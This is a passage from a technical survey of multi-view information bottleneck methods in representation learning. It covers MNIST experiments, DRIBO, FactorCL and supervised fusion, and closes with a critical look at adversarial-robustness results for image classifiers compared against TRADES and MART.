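The authors made two views of each image of a handwritten digit by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing it slightly and corrupting 20% of its pixels. They trained the encoders without labels, then measured the information in the codes and fitted a linear classifier to them using either ten labels, one per digit, or all 60,000. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes 2.3 nats of information.

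| Method | I(X;Z), nats | I(Z;Y), nats | Accuracy, 10 labels | Accuracy, 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 55.9% | 96.0% |
| InfoMax, one view | 13.7 | 2.2 | 35.0% | 78.2% |
| InfoMax, two views | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Two-view bottleneck, InfoNCE | 4.6 | 2.1 | 81.8% | 97.8% |
| Two-view bottleneck, Jensen-Shannon | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |

In the last row, the code held almost nothing except the identity of the digit, and ten labels worked nearly as well as 60,000. When plotted, the codes formed roughly ten clusters, so one labeled example was enough to identify each cluster. Even with all the labels, the accuracy was below the 98.6% of the ordinary supervised network in the VIB experiments.

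The information figures are estimates from separately trained networks, with the highest and lowest 5% of values removed. They come from a lower bound, so the codes may hold more information about the image than the table shows. The accuracy with ten labels doesn't depend on these estimates, so it is stronger evidence.

The result is better than the theory predicts. Two altered copies of one handwritten 3 share details beyond the digit itself, such as the slant of the strokes or the shape of the loops, and a person could often use these to pick out the matching copy from among other 3s. A code that kept everything the copies share would keep these details too, but the measured code had lost nearly all of them.

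The estimator may explain part of this. Suppose the codes form k equally common groups with no overlap. For an ideal critic, the Jensen-Shannon score is then

−ln(1 + 1/k) − ln(1 + k)/k

Going from one group to ten raises the score from −1.39 to −0.34. Splitting each of the ten groups in two adds only 0.13, although it raises the mutual information by 0.69 nats. The score therefore rewards details beyond the ten digits only slightly, and the KL term can easily outweigh that reward. InfoNCE rewards such details more, at least until it nears its ceiling, and in the experiment it produced a code with nearly twice as much information and much lower accuracy with ten labels. The near-perfect compression is therefore probably due in part to a convenient match between the estimator and a dataset with ten classes.

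The amount of pixel damage affected the codes roughly as the theory predicts. As more pixels were damaged, the bottleneck code lost irrelevant information, while the two-view InfoMax code hardly changed. When the damage approached 100% of the pixels, the views no longer shared the digit and the bottleneck's accuracy dropped. One exception was that the bottleneck code lost some label information when very few pixels were damaged and regained it when more were. Federici and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem.

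It is less clear how much the original loss helps with natural photos. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MVEB*, cite work in which it did little better than SimCLR, a standard method that matches augmented copies of images without a compression penalty. They rewrite the objective for encoders without noise and reduce it to

−E[z₂ᵀz₁] − β H(z₁)

for codes of length 1. The first term makes the codes of the two views point in the same direction, and the second spreads the codes of different images apart. A linear classifier on the resulting codes reached 76.9% on ImageNet. But the exact I(v₁;z₁|v₂) can be infinite for a continuous code without noise, so the link to compression is looser than in the original method. Wen and colleagues also argue that SimCLR and similar methods already pursue the same two aims.

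Researchers still use the assumption behind the method. *Pre-training Graph Neural Networks on 2D and 3D Molecular Structures* (2025) treats a molecule's 2D and 3D structures as two views, and *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the assumption to derive a method for training on images. Other researchers, including Wen, Zheng and colleagues in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), consider it too restrictive for combinations such as images and text.

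### DRIBO: control with a distracting background

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If it sees its surroundings through a camera, it may rely on irrelevant parts of the picture and fail when they change. To prevent this, *DRIBO* (Fan and Li, 2022) adds the two-view loss to the agent's training.

The two views are random 84 by 84 pixel crops of the same 100 by 100 pixel frame. Because the agent acts over time, the encoder receives the current frame together with its own previous code and the last action. At each time step t, the loss is

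−I(sₜ¹;sₜ² | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + β Dₜ

where sₜ¹ and sₜ² are the codes of the two crops, aₜ₋₁ is the last action and Dₜ is the symmetrised divergence between the encoder's two distributions. Training averages this over sequences of 32 frames and adds it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, either SAC or PPO. The estimate of shared information is InfoNCE, and β rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³.

Fan and Li tested DRIBO on simulated robots with videos playing behind them. The training videos showed people arranging flowers, and the test videos showed many other activities. After 880,000 steps, DRIBO's returns were on average 25% higher than the second-best method's, and up to 51% higher. The other methods tested included PI-SAC, which uses a version of CEB, and CURL, which matches crops without a compression penalty. Both scored well with the training videos but much worse with the new ones.

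DRIBO differs from the other methods in more than its loss, since most of them received three stacked frames and had no recurrent encoder. An ablation that removed only the KL term is more informative. Without the term, DRIBO's returns were much lower on the new videos. The term made little difference on plain backgrounds, where DRIBO only matched the best existing methods. Longer training sequences also helped, so part of DRIBO's advantage comes from learning over time.

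The two-view argument doesn't fully explain why the KL term helps. The two crops overlap in at least 65% of their area, so most of the background video appears in both. By the method's definition, that part of the video is shared information, which the loss favors keeping in the code. The agent's rewards also train the encoder, and perhaps the KL term makes the encoder more likely to drop details that don't help earn them. The videos are ordinary distractions, not adversarial attacks.

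In a second test, agents trained on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and then played unseen levels. For some games, Fan and Li altered the picture differently, for example by blanking out part of it. DRIBO scored higher than IDAAC, the strongest rival, in nine games. In Heist, it scored 7.7 against IDAAC's 3.5, but in Plunder it scored 5.8 against 23.3.

Fan and Li trace such failures to the mismatched pairs. InfoNCE compares each code with the others in the batch, including codes from other moments of the same game. In Plunder, a marker in the corner shows which ships to sink and stays the same throughout a game. It therefore doesn't help distinguish one moment from another, so the loss does little to make the encoder keep it, even though the player needs it to do well.

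## Combining views that hold different information

In a video of a moving object, the sound may help to identify the object, but tracking it requires the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind HBaR, use a similar example in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* to argue that views rarely share all the information that every task needs. The two-view loss discards whatever only one view contains, so it can discard information about the label.

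### Two ways to lose the label

Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, with v₁ = (a, b) and v₂ = (a, c). Only a is shared, so, as in the earlier two-bit example, the best code for each view keeps a and nothing else. How much of the label survives depends on what the label is:

| Label Y | I(Y;v₁) | I(Y;v₂) | I(Y;v₁,v₂) | Label information in the two codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
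| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b XOR c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the label is b, the first view determines the label, but the code contains no information about it. Giving more weight to shared information doesn't help, because keeping b adds 1 to the loss at any weight. Removing the penalty only gives codes with and without b the same loss, since no term in the loss rewards keeping b.

The codes also lose the label b XOR c. Only b and c together determine it, so checking each view separately would find no label information to lose.

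Federici and colleagues prove a bound that covers such cases:

I(Y;z₁) ≥ I(Y;v₁,v₂) − I(v₁;v₂|z₁) − I(Y;v₁|v₂) − I(Y;v₂|v₁)

The last two terms measure how far the views are from mutual redundancy. The right side is 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0 for the label b and 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the label b XOR c. The bound is correct for both labels but guarantees nothing.

Real views usually fall somewhere between these examples and full redundancy. In the MIR-Flickr experiment with photos and user tags, the number of labelled photos ranged from 100 to 10,000. Strong compression helped a lot when labels were scarce and hurt slightly when all 10,000 were available. With only 100 labelled photos and 1,024 numbers in each code, a classifier can easily fit irrelevant details, so removing them may help more than losing some label information hurts. With 10,000 photos, the classifier can learn to ignore most of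 those details itself, and the lost label information starts to matter.

This fits the authors' suspicion that the tags leave out part of what the photos show, but they did not test this by measuring I(Y;v₁|v₂). The strong penalty might also have removed some shared information.

### How much the views should share

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, defend an approximate form of the multi-view assumption. They require only that I(v₁;Y|v₂) is small, since this quantity limits how much label information a code loses by keeping only what the views share. They consider this requirement mild for two altered copies of one image, since the alterations change its style but not its content. Their exceptions include noise strong enough to hide the object. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and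 linear models*, similarly show that when both views are redundant about the label, a linear function of the learned codes predicts the label almost as well as possible.

Tsai and colleagues also calculate that even the most compressed code that keeps everything the views share still contains I(v₁;v₂|Y), the information they share beyond the label.

In one experiment they used photos from the MS COCO dataset and their captions, deliberately choosing views that might violate the assumption. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder to match each photo to its captions, then added a penalty on the squared distance between the two codes. With unit noise, this is the same penalty as in the two-view bottleneck. The penalty improved a linear classifier that recognised 91 kinds of object in the photos.

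The result shows that removing unshared information can help even with very different views. But captions tend to name the objects in a photo, so much of the label information was probably shared. The benefit also depended heavily on the penalty's weight, and was largest when the penalty was about a tenth the size of the matching loss.

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) change the views rather than the loss. Contrastive learning trains encoders to tell true pairs of views from mismatched ones, for example with the InfoNCE loss. Their "InfoMin" principle minimises the mutual information between the views, I(v₁;v₂), while both views keep all the label information. If the views share less than the label information, the code misses part of it, and if they share more, the code also holds irrelevant details.

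They tested the idea on videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph. One view was a series of frames and the other was a single later frame, altered so that it shared only chosen factors with the first view. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer for each of three tasks:

| Factors the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
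| digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| all three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. In each of the first three rows, the encoder does best on the task that depends on the shared factor, as expected from the bit example.

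The last two rows are more worrying because the code has lost the digit even though the views share it. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contains more information and serves as a shortcut. Recognising the photograph is nearly enough to pick out the matching frame, so the encoder gains little from learning the digit as well. The theory assumes that a code keeps everything the views share, but training didn't produce such a code here, so mutual redundancy doesn't guarantee a useful code in practice.

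Tian and colleagues also trained a network to recombine the colour channels of each image and split them into two views that shared as little information as possible. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the views learned from RGB channels gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the original channels, a difference well within the variation between runs. Views learned from YDbDr, which separates brightness from colour, lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. When the network was also trained with 5,000 labels to keep class information in both views, accuracy rose to 86.0% for RGB and 87.0% for YDbDr. Reducing the shared information was reliably useful only when labels limited what could be removed.

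### The case for keeping more

Wang and colleagues object to minimal codes because the later tasks are unknown when training starts. They add a reward for I(v₁;z₁), which a bottleneck penalises. One version trains a second network to reconstruct the image from its code, and the other pushes the codes of different images apart.

They added the reward to SimCLR, the standard method for matching augmented copies, and tested the frozen codes on the training dataset and on others. These are the accuracies in per cent without and with reconstruction:

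| Training images | Same dataset | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.76 → 85.78 | 42.81 → 54.16 | 92.41 → 95.84 |
| STL-10 | 78.74 → 79.21 | 49.41 → 60.46 | 80.25 → 94.73 |
| ImageNet | 61.01 → 61.60 | 93.52 → 94.53 | 95.27 → 96.47 |

The reward hardly changed accuracy on the original dataset but improved it on the new ones, by as much as 14 points. The augmentations may explain this. They included random flips and colour changes, which rarely change the class of a CIFAR-10 image. But colour helps to distinguish flowers, and a flip makes a left-turn sign look like a right-turn sign. After augmentation, the views therefore no longer shared some information that was useful for these tasks.

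The gains were much smaller after training on ImageNet, at about one point for both flowers and traffic signs. A large, varied dataset may lead the encoder to keep more useful details even without the reward. Too large a reward lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant information in the code. Their results therefore support keeping more than the minimum information, but not all of it.

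Wang and colleagues also tested Federici and colleagues' KL penalty. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR with noise in its codes scored 85.81% without the penalty and 86.20% with it. The penalty lowered accuracy from 44.41% to 43.88% on the flower dataset and raised it from 92.41% to 93.01% on the traffic-sign dataset. They conclude that ordinary contrastive codes are already close to minimal, so the penalty has little to remove.

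That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Federici and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, where the penalty removed most of a two-view code's information about the image. Wang and colleagues didn't estimate the information in their codes. They also chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a weak penalty might have changed little even if the codes were not minimal. Their experiment shows that this penalty made little difference to SimCLR's accuracy, but it doesn't show that SimCLR's codes are minimal.

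The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues concede that their assumption, which usually holds for tasks on new datasets, may fail on the training dataset. Tian and colleagues likewise find that the best views depend on the task. A minimal code is reasonable if the task is known and the views share the information that task requires, but risky if the code has to serve unspecified tasks.

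### Separate codes for shared and unique information

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, try to avoid this choice by learning separate codes for the information that the views share and the information that only one of them has. They split the total label information into three parts:

I(v₁,v₂;Y) = S + U₁ + U₂

Here U₁ = I(v₁;Y|v₂) and U₂ = I(v₂;Y|v₁) are the unique parts, and S = I(v₁;v₂) − I(v₁;v₂|Y) is the shared part. For the label b, the values are S = 0, U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.

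The exclusive-or label gives a stranger result. The views share 1 bit, a, but given the label they share 2, because b then reveals c. So S = 1 − 2 = −1, while U₁ and U₂ are both 1. A negative amount of shared information is hard to interpret. It also contradicts a theorem by Liang and colleagues that codes limited to shared information hold exactly S bits about the label, since mutual information can't be negative and the true figure here is 0. Wang and colleagues' main theorem, which subtracts I(v₁;Y|v₂) from I(v₁;Y), also gives −1. Both formulas need an extra condition that rules out such labels.

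The FactorCL method works better than the theorem, at least when it has labels. It learns four codes, with one shared and one unique code for each of the two views. The first view's unique code maximises I(z;Y|v₂), so it keeps b whether the label is b or b XOR c. In the second case, the other view's unique code keeps c. The final classifier then has to combine the two bits non-linearly, because a linear classifier on codes computed from separate views can't represent an exclusive-or.

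Without labels, FactorCL uses an augmented copy of each view, v₁′ and v₂′, in place of Y. The unique part for the first view becomes

U₁ ≈ I(v₁;v₁′) − I(v₁;v₂) + I(v₁;v₂|v₁′,v₂′)

The first term rewards information that survives the augmentation. The other two remove the part of it that the second view also has. Training raises lower bounds on the added terms and lowers an upper bound on the subtracted term. The upper bound reuses the critic trained for the lower bound, which saves computation, but it is proven to be an upper bound only if the critic is perfect.

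The replacement works if a view and its augmented copy share only information about the task. To learn the label b, a developer therefore needs an augmentation that scrambles a and leaves b unchanged, and choosing one requires knowledge of the task. If the label is b XOR c, augmenting the two views separately can't usefully meet this condition. Neither view alone has any information about the label, so meeting it would mean that each view shared nothing with its copy, and both b and c would be lost.

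Liang and colleagues tested FactorCL on synthetic data with controlled amounts of shared and unique information. SimCLR and SupCon, a contrastive method that uses labels, both became less accurate as more of the label information was unique. A method that matches views both with each other and with their own copies recovered when all the information was unique, but did worse at other ratios. FactorCL was the most accurate throughout.

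The synthetic data follow the same split as the method, so they show that it works as designed, but not how often real data split this way. The paper also reports the best results to date on six real datasets, with tasks that included detecting sarcasm and humour, and predicting disease and death from health indicators and sensor readings. In medicine especially, one sensor often measures something that no other does.

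### Letting labels decide

If labels are available during training, a bottleneck can use them to decide what each view should contribute. Federici and colleagues cite *Deep Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2019) as an earlier method that takes this supervised route. The basic design compresses each view into its own code, fuses the codes and predicts the label from the result. A simple objective for it is to maximise

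I(Y;z₁,z₂) − β I(v₁;z₁) − β I(v₂;z₂)

With β = 0.1, the three-bit example gives these scores:

| Label | First code keeps | Second code keeps | Label information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | nothing | 1 | 0.9 |
| b XOR c | b | c | 1 | 0.8 |
| b XOR c | b | nothing | 0 | −0.1 |
| a | a | nothing | 1 | 0.9 |
| a | a | a | 1 | 0.8 |

The best codes now keep b when the label is b, and both b and c when the label is their exclusive-or. This is the main advantage over the two-view loss, which always keeps a.

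Training may still fail to find the solution for the exclusive-or. If both codes start empty, adding only b to the first code or only c to the second lowers the score from 0 to −0.1. The benefit appears only when the network learns both. Starting with a very small β would make this failure less likely. Fischer and Alemi did this for other reasons, as did Federici and colleagues.

Huang, El Gamal and El Gamal (2022) note in *On the Multi-View Information Bottleneck Representation* that the complexity of computing the best joint code grows exponentially with the number of views. They propose two formulations that need less computation. One is based on consensus between the views and suits codes that overlap a lot, while the other builds the code incrementally and suits codes that overlap little. They report better classification than earlier methods under a broad range of conditions.

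### When a view is missing or corrupted

Compression can make a fused classifier more fragile. In the last two rows of the table, both views contain the label a, but keeping a second copy incurs a penalty of 0.1 and adds no information. The best solution therefore stores a in only one code. If that code's view is missing at test time, the classifier has to guess, even though the other view contains a. The unsupervised two-view loss keeps a in both codes, so either view is enough to predict the label.

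One way to keep the second copy is to penalize each code only for superfluous information, as CEB does. The penalties become I(v₁;z₁|Y) and I(v₂;z₂|Y). A copy of the label then adds no penalty, so the objective no longer favors dropping the second copy, although it doesn't reward keeping it either.

Leaving out views at random during training can make a second copy of a worth keeping. Suppose each view is missing 10% of the time, independently of the other, the classifier knows which views are present, and the penalty applies only to those. One copy of a then provides 0.9 bits of label information on average, and two copies provide 0.99. The second copy adds 0.09 bits of label information and 0.9β to the penalty, so it is worth keeping if β is below 0.1, the probability that a view is missing.

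No training method can replace information that only the missing view had. If the label is b and the first view is missing, every classifier is right half the time. The same is true if the label is b XOR c and either view is missing.

A corrupted view is harder to handle than a missing one, because the corruption may go undetected. Suppose each view contains a copy of the label, wrong 10% of the time in the first view and 30% in the second. The first copy holds 0.53 bits about the label, the second 0.12, and both together 0.57. The second view adds only about 0.04 bits, and at β = 0.1 the objective favours dropping it. Clean test data would not expose any problem, because the best prediction always follows the first view and is right 90% of the time with or without the second.

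Suppose the first camera breaks after training and its copy becomes random. Accuracy falls to 50%, although the second view alone would still give 70%. Keeping the second code would not alone prevent this, because a classifier trained on the original error rates would keep following the first view.

A noisy encoder like VIB's can do better if the corruption is visible in the input, because it can learn to raise its noise level σ for a blurred or noisy picture. A simple way to fuse two such codes is to weight each mean μ by 1/σ². If a clear view gives μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and a damaged one gives μ = −1 and σ = 2, the weighted average is 1.82, so the damaged view has little influence.

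Corrupting the views independently during training can help the two-view loss compress the representation, as the damaged pixels did on MNIST. But training does not teach an encoder to raise σ for kinds of damage absent from the training data, and an attacker can search for changes that produce a wrong μ with a small σ.

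## Treating the attacked input as a second view

A noisy encoder can learn to rely less on a damaged view only if it has seen similar damage in training. An adversarial attack can provide that damage by generating the second view. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information* (Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues, 2022) treats a clean image x and its adversarial version x′ as two views of the same object, and trains a classifier to keep only the information they share. Since the perturbation exists only in x′, a representation limited to shared information should exclude it.

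### The loss and a training step

The method takes the two-view loss and adds two cross-entropy terms, because here the labels are available:

α CE(x′, y) + (1 − α) CE(x, y) + β D − λ I(z;z′)

The codes z and z′ come from x and x′, and D is the symmetrised KL divergence between the distributions of z and z′. For CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 4 and λ = 0.001.

As in the original two-view method, D is an upper bound on the view-specific information and I(z;z′) is a lower bound on the shared information. But Yu and colleagues replace I(z;z′) with HSIC, which gave higher robust accuracy than two direct estimators of mutual information. HSIC doesn't bound mutual information, so their training loss doesn't bound the exact objective.

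A training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. PGD attacks the current network, taking ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031 to raise the cross-entropy for the true label. The result is x′.
2. A layer just before the final one outputs means and standard deviations for x and for x′, and the program draws one code from each distribution.
3. The program computes D from the means and standard deviations, and HSIC from the two sets of codes in the batch.
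4. The classifier predicts the label from both codes, and gradient descent updates the network to lower the total loss.

As in the original method, β starts small, at 0.001. It reaches its final value only after about 100 passes over the data.

### Where the protection comes from

D bounds I(x;z|x′), which is probably close to zero for any network. Almost any two photographs in a dataset differ by more than 16 brightness levels at some pixel, so an image attacked with a budget of 8 levels could have come from only one original. The attacked view x′ then identifies the clean image x, and the code z adds no further information about x. This makes I(x;z|x′) zero even if z keeps the whole image, so all of D is error in the bound.

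That error is useful because D is large when a small change to the pixels moves the code a long way, so it measures the sensitivity to the input that the plain bottleneck objective does not account for. Information bottleneck distillation similarly matched a robust teacher's features on attacked images. Here, the network's own code for the clean image replaces the teacher's features.

The shared-information term gives no such protection. In the earlier example with x1 = 10y and x2 = 0.01y, suppose the code is the sign of x2 and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. The attack flips every code, so z = y and z′ = −y. Since z and z′ still determine each other, I(z;z′) is 1 bit, the same as for the robust code based on x1. HSIC can't distinguish the fragile code from the robust one either, because flipping every sign leaves the pairwise similarities unchanged. D does distinguish them, since with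 unit noise it is 2 nats for the fragile code and 0 for the robust one.

An ablation on a ResNet-18 fits this analysis. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy was 45.57% with the two cross-entropy terms alone, 54.77% with D added and 55.51% with the full loss. By the paper's formula, HSIC can't exceed 1, so at a weight of 0.001 it should hardly affect the loss. With weights up to ten times larger, robust accuracy stayed between 55.37% and 55.57%.

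Yu and colleagues argue that the shared-information term also prevents a trivial solution in which every image gets the same code and D is zero. The original two-view loss needs the term for this, but when labels are available, the cross-entropy terms already penalise such a code because it can't be used to predict them.

### What differs from TRADES

TRADES had already used a penalty of this kind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Cross-entropy on clean images addresses the first part, and a divergence between predictions addresses the second:

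CE(x, y) + w · max over allowed x′ of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x′))

Raising w from 0.1 to 5 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The usual setting is w = 6, which *SORA* (2026) still uses for its TRADES baseline.

The two methods make the attacked image x′ differently. TRADES looks for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction for x, without using the label. The divergence between the two predictions is smallest when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero and the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x. Yu et al.'s method instead looks for an x′ that increases the loss on the true label, and it also trains on x′ with that label.

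They also compare codes, whereas TRADES compares class probabilities. Under TRADES, an attack can move the code freely as long as the prediction stays the same, but D penalises every movement. The choice made little difference in practice. When Yu and colleagues applied their two extra terms to the class probabilities, the ResNet-18 scored between 55.09% and 55.56% under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.58% when the terms were applied to the code. On a Wide ResNet, the code version was 0.7 points better on both clean and attacked images.

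### Redundancy and unseen attacks

The two-view argument assumes mutual redundancy. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) objects that this assumption ignores what a single view can contribute to prediction. The objection matters less here, because the only thing unique to the attacked view is a perturbation that the network should ignore.

However, x′ can hold label information that x lacks if the attack uses the training label. For example, if a picture could be either a cat or a dog, an attack that pushes it away from its training label reveals which label that was. TRADES avoids this because its attack doesn't use the label. On datasets where most images have one clear label, the leak is probably small.

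A more serious problem is that redundancy is too weak a condition. Zhang and colleagues describe a classification task in which x lies between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has 0% error on clean inputs and 100% under attack, because every input has a stripe of the other class within reach. Yet if the attack always moves an input into the neighbouring stripe, the original label can still be inferred from the attacked input, since it is the opposite of the new stripe's label. The views are therefore redundant even though the perturbation has changed the class.

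For robustness, the code has to stay nearly the same for every x′ within the budget, and training checks only the x′ that PGD finds. Suppose a network relies on one fragile feature and ignores a second. The attack changes only the first, because the gradient for the second is zero. Both views then contain the second feature unchanged, and the loss treats it as shared information worth keeping. If the network switches to that feature, the next round of attacks will expose it, which is why training has to make new attacked views all the time. (This also means that I(x;x′), which the paper's derivation treats as constant, changes as the network learns.)

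Training does not correct for attacks it never includes. A feature that survives every change of 0.031 per pixel may fail at 0.05, or under a rotation. Misleading gradients can also keep PGD from finding a damaging x′. The two codes then stay close and D is small, although adversarial examples may exist elsewhere within the budget. TRADES and ordinary adversarial training have the same limitation, and the bottleneck terms don't remove it.

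### Accuracy under attack

The tests used a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on the other datasets. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | TRADES | 99.14 | 96.44 | 97.28 | 92.90 |
| | MART | 99.28 | 96.75 | 97.32 | 92.60 |
| | Shared information | 99.10 | 96.64 | 98.23 | 95.76 |
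| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.83 | 52.04 | 69.03 | 49.54 |
| | MART | 81.57 | 53.07 | 73.72 | 50.60 |
| | Shared information | 81.87 | 54.30 | 77.43 | 57.40 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | TRADES | 85.73 | 53.55 | 69.43 | 51.20 |
| | MART | 85.99 | 54.35 | 75.27 | 53.20 |
| | Shared information | 86.25 | 55.11 | 79.84 | 57.70 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | TRADES | 56.97 | 25.93 | 35.97 | 24.50 |
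| | MART | 57.72 | 29.29 | 41.38 | 27.10 |
| | Shared information | 60.66 | 32.82 | 55.18 | 32.25 |

For MNIST, the paper gives the AutoAttack budget as 0.3 in one place and 0.031 in another. 0.3 is more likely, because AutoAttack lowered every method's accuracy more than PGD did with a budget of 0.3.

The AutoAttack accuracies reported for the shared-information method on CIFAR-10 are too high. One of them, 57.40% for a ResNet-18, would be about five points above the best ResNet-18 trained without synthetic images in the earlier RobustBench comparison. On both networks, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD. AutoAttack includes an improved, 100-step version of PGD, so it should lower accuracy further, as it did for TRADES and MART. Given the PGD results, the robust accuracy of the two networks is at most 54.30% and 55.11%.

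The random code is a likely cause. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary may fool the network with one draw of the noise and fail with the next. For this reason, Croce and Hein leave FAB out when they test randomised models, and they accept a step of Square Attack only if it helps on average over 20 passes. The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for small changes. On the ResNet-18, the method led TRADES by 8.4 points under that attack and 7.9 under AutoAttack, but by only 2.3 under PGD.

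Yu and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over the noise. Even averaging may not be enough for AutoAttack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) averaged ten gradients per step and still found AutoAttack much weaker than other averaged attacks on randomly transformed images. However, the CleverHans blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) reports that averaging helps only if a defence is sufficiently random, and that ordinary attacks with more steps otherwise work well. The PGD figures may therefore be roughly right, but confirming them would require an averaged attack.

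The comparison under PGD also depends on when training stops. With early stopping, the shared-information ResNet-18 scored 54.23% under 40-step PGD and MART scored 54.15%, which cut the lead from 1.2 points to 0.08. The TRADES baseline may also be weak, since Croce and Hein measured 53.08% under AutoAttack for the original TRADES Wide ResNet, about two points more than the version in the table scored. The lead on CIFAR-100 is larger and harder to explain this way.

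The paper's black-box tests are inconclusive. Yu and colleagues generated the attacked images on a separate ResNet-50, so even Square Attack did not use the defended network to find them. Their method had 83.53% accuracy under Square Attack, higher than its 82.28% on clean images. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack directly against the original TRADES network, which had 59.43% accuracy under the attack.

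Another test used an attack that moved each image's code towards that of a different image. At a budget of 15/255, the shared-information network kept 59.20% accuracy, compared with 57.13% for MART and 51.46% for TRADES. Training had used the same attack at 10/255, so this tests a larger budget but not an unfamiliar attack. The paper includes no attack designed to account for the method's random layer.

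*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation* (2022) estimates how much the network's output depends on the natural part of an attacked input and how much on the adversarial part, then trains the network to increase the first dependence and reduce the second. This avoids one weakness of I(z;z′), which can be high because both codes respond predictably to the attack.

### Attacks on several real views

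An attacker may be able to change only one of two real views, such as pictures from two cameras. The intact view helps only if the classifier limits the influence of the attacked one. Suppose both views have codes with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, where a positive value means the correct class, and the classifier weights each mean by 1/σ². An attacker who drives the first code to μ = −2 and σ = 0.25 gives it four times the weight of the second. The fused mean is then −1.2, so the classifier is wrong.

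A majority vote among three separate classifiers would survive that attack, because the attacker would have to fool two of them. If the attacker can change every view, the vote is only as robust as the individual classifiers. The two-view loss pulls codes together only for the pairs in its training data, so it doesn't make those classifiers robust.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have attacked a multi-view bottleneck model, so the evidence comes from other models that combine several inputs. *AI Safety in Practice* (2024) cites an earlier study in which attacking only one type of input significantly degraded the whole model. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked one type of input at a time using PGD, which requires access to gradients. Some types were much more vulnerable than others, and concentrating the perturbation on those made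 the attack stronger. The paper's proposed defence penalises the size of the gradient for every type of input.

*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the accuracy of three classifiers when an attacker changes one randomly chosen view. Its own method, RDML, is designed to separate the perturbation from the clean features.

| Method | PIE, ε = 8/255 | PIE, ε = 0.1 | MSRC, ε = 8/255 | MSRC, ε = 0.1 |
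|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDML | 88.97% | 94.26% | 89.05% | 89.52% |
| TMNR | 73.68% | 59.12% | 76.19% | 73.33% |
| PDF | 11.28% | 8.53% | 59.52% | 51.43% |

PDF's 11.28% accuracy shows how little protection untouched views can give. RDML does far better, but its accuracy on PIE rose by five points when the attack budget more than tripled. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. The increase may be due to chance, since the standard deviation at 8/255 is about four points, or the attack may have failed to find adversarial examples. All the methods became less accurate when the attacker changed more of the views.
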